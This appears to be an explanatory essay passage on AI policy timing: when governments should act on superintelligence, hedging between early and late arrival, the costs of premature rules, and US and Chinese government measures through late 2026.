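Setting the trigger early enough is hard. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare and thinks AI would become dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years, so the government should act when AI can complete tasks of about 15 hours. That is close to the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. If the length doubles every 89 days, it will grow about 300-fold, and the government should have acted when AI could complete tasks of about 34 minutes, which the best models could do some time ago.

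A trigger therefore works best for things a government can do quickly, such as starting an emergency plan it has already written and rehearsed. Hiring experts and passing laws are slow, so the government has to start on them well before any trigger is met. People may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met, as Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra have over "dramatic acceleration", so someone other than the AI company should decide.

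### Preparations for early and late dates

Some plans are worthwhile only if superintelligence arrives soon. Ord recommends that governments and universities hedge by giving this possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for an early arrival. Suppose a dollar spent on emergency measures does five units of good if superintelligence arrives within five years, and a dollar spent on slower projects does one unit if it arrives later. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected value of a dollar is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for emergency measures and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for slower projects. This advantage would shrink as more money went to emergency measures and the most useful ones were completed, so a sensible government would fund some of each.

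Ord worries that specialists in AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and bet on one. Founding a research field or training students can take five years or more to produce results, but may eventually do much more good than a quick project. His example is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found when they met about ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord once decided there wasn't time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He now thinks this was probably a mistake, because a one in five chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

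Plans for later dates shouldn't depend too much on present conditions. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, that will be two US presidential terms from now, and different companies may lead the industry. American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Ord concludes that people who plan for such dates should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is powerful today.

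Other preparations are useful on almost any date. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose six in their paper for Forethought on the intelligence explosion:

- Prevent a small group from gaining extreme power, for example by spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many people.
- Make it more likely that the politicians and executives who control advanced AI are competent, responsible and accountable.
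- Build AI tools that help people find the truth, negotiate and make decisions, and test them before they are urgently needed.
- Remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.
- Begin work on laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.
- Help more people understand an intelligence explosion, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to make decisions.

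MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of these problems will come before any trustworthy superintelligence exists. They agree that a superintelligence might solve others, and it could do so better and faster than people can now. But some solutions work only in advance. Rival countries, for example, might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

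They also think the pace of events would make good decisions difficult. They ask readers to imagine the technological and political changes of the last century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

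Their prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade is less secure. They estimate that the research work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the models grows tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The faster growth would have an enormous effect if AI could replace human researchers, but it can't yet do so in work that needs scientific judgment. Most of their six proposals would still be worthwhile if progress were much slower. Accountable executives and better tools for making decisions would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, though laws about digital beings might not be.

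### The costs of planning too early

Early plans can be badly designed. Many proposals limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than ability. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold every year. If that continued for five years, a developer could obey a limit set today and still train a model that would now take 243 times the permitted computing power. Lawmakers could keep the limit from becoming outdated by requiring regular reviews, or by making it expire unless they renew it.

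Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $40 million. If a dangerous system is many years away, the public will have less competition in the meantime and gain little safety. Regulators could reduce this effect by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, although a start-up that builds one would still have to pay for the audits.

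People who give early warnings can also lose credibility. Many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, although 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median date by the time it was written. Ord expects critics to dismiss its authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes quietly. A forecaster who gave Kokotajlo's whole distribution would have nothing to take back in 2028, but a distribution is harder to fit into a headline. Campaigners who name a single year may get more attention now but find it harder to persuade anyone later, when the danger could be greater.

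### What governments had begun by December 2026

When the American government uses the phrase "super intelligence" now, it usually means ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that makes federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. That meaning is broad enough to include a program that recommends films.

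The order is almost entirely promotional. It places no duties on companies and has no penalties. Its stated purpose, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), is to reflect the technology's abilities and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The one part that could matter later instructs the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November. If Congress adopted the definition, it could change which products existing AI laws cover. It could also make planning harder, because if the law called every chatbot a super intelligence, legislators would need another term for a machine that greatly exceeds the best people.

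On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to prevent the models from accessing systems they shouldn't. They also promised to have internal teams check these controls, along with outside audits and oversight by their boards.

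These preparations would be useful whether superintelligence arrived in 2028, in 2060 or never. But the accord is one page long and voluntary, and Trump described it as self-policing. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary promises can gradually affect what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That could give the accord some force in a lawsuit after an accident, but it wouldn't stop a company from breaking its promises beforehand.

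In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary system for government experts to examine the most advanced models before release. If companies take part, officials will gain experience that they couldn't acquire quickly in an emergency. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Crowell & Moring quote its official aim as making sure that the United States continues to lead the world in the technology, which is different from being ready for it. Nobody can tell which aim will matter more until the report appears.

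Planned talks between the United States and China could be more important. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help them avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wants a direct channel for each side to warn the other about serious incidents.

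A direct channel between governments is a good example of a plan that needs no date. It is cheap and quick to set up, and it would be valuable on the first day of a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a hotline the following year and kept it through the rest of the Cold War.

So far, the dialogue has produced more promises than results. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Three days before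 the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think disputes like this could test the countries' improved relations. If they do, the dialogue would probably suffer too.

None of these measures appears to commit either government to a specific response when AI reaches a given level of ability. The Super Intelligence Force could propose such commitments in its report, and the two countries could discuss them in their dialogue without first agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.
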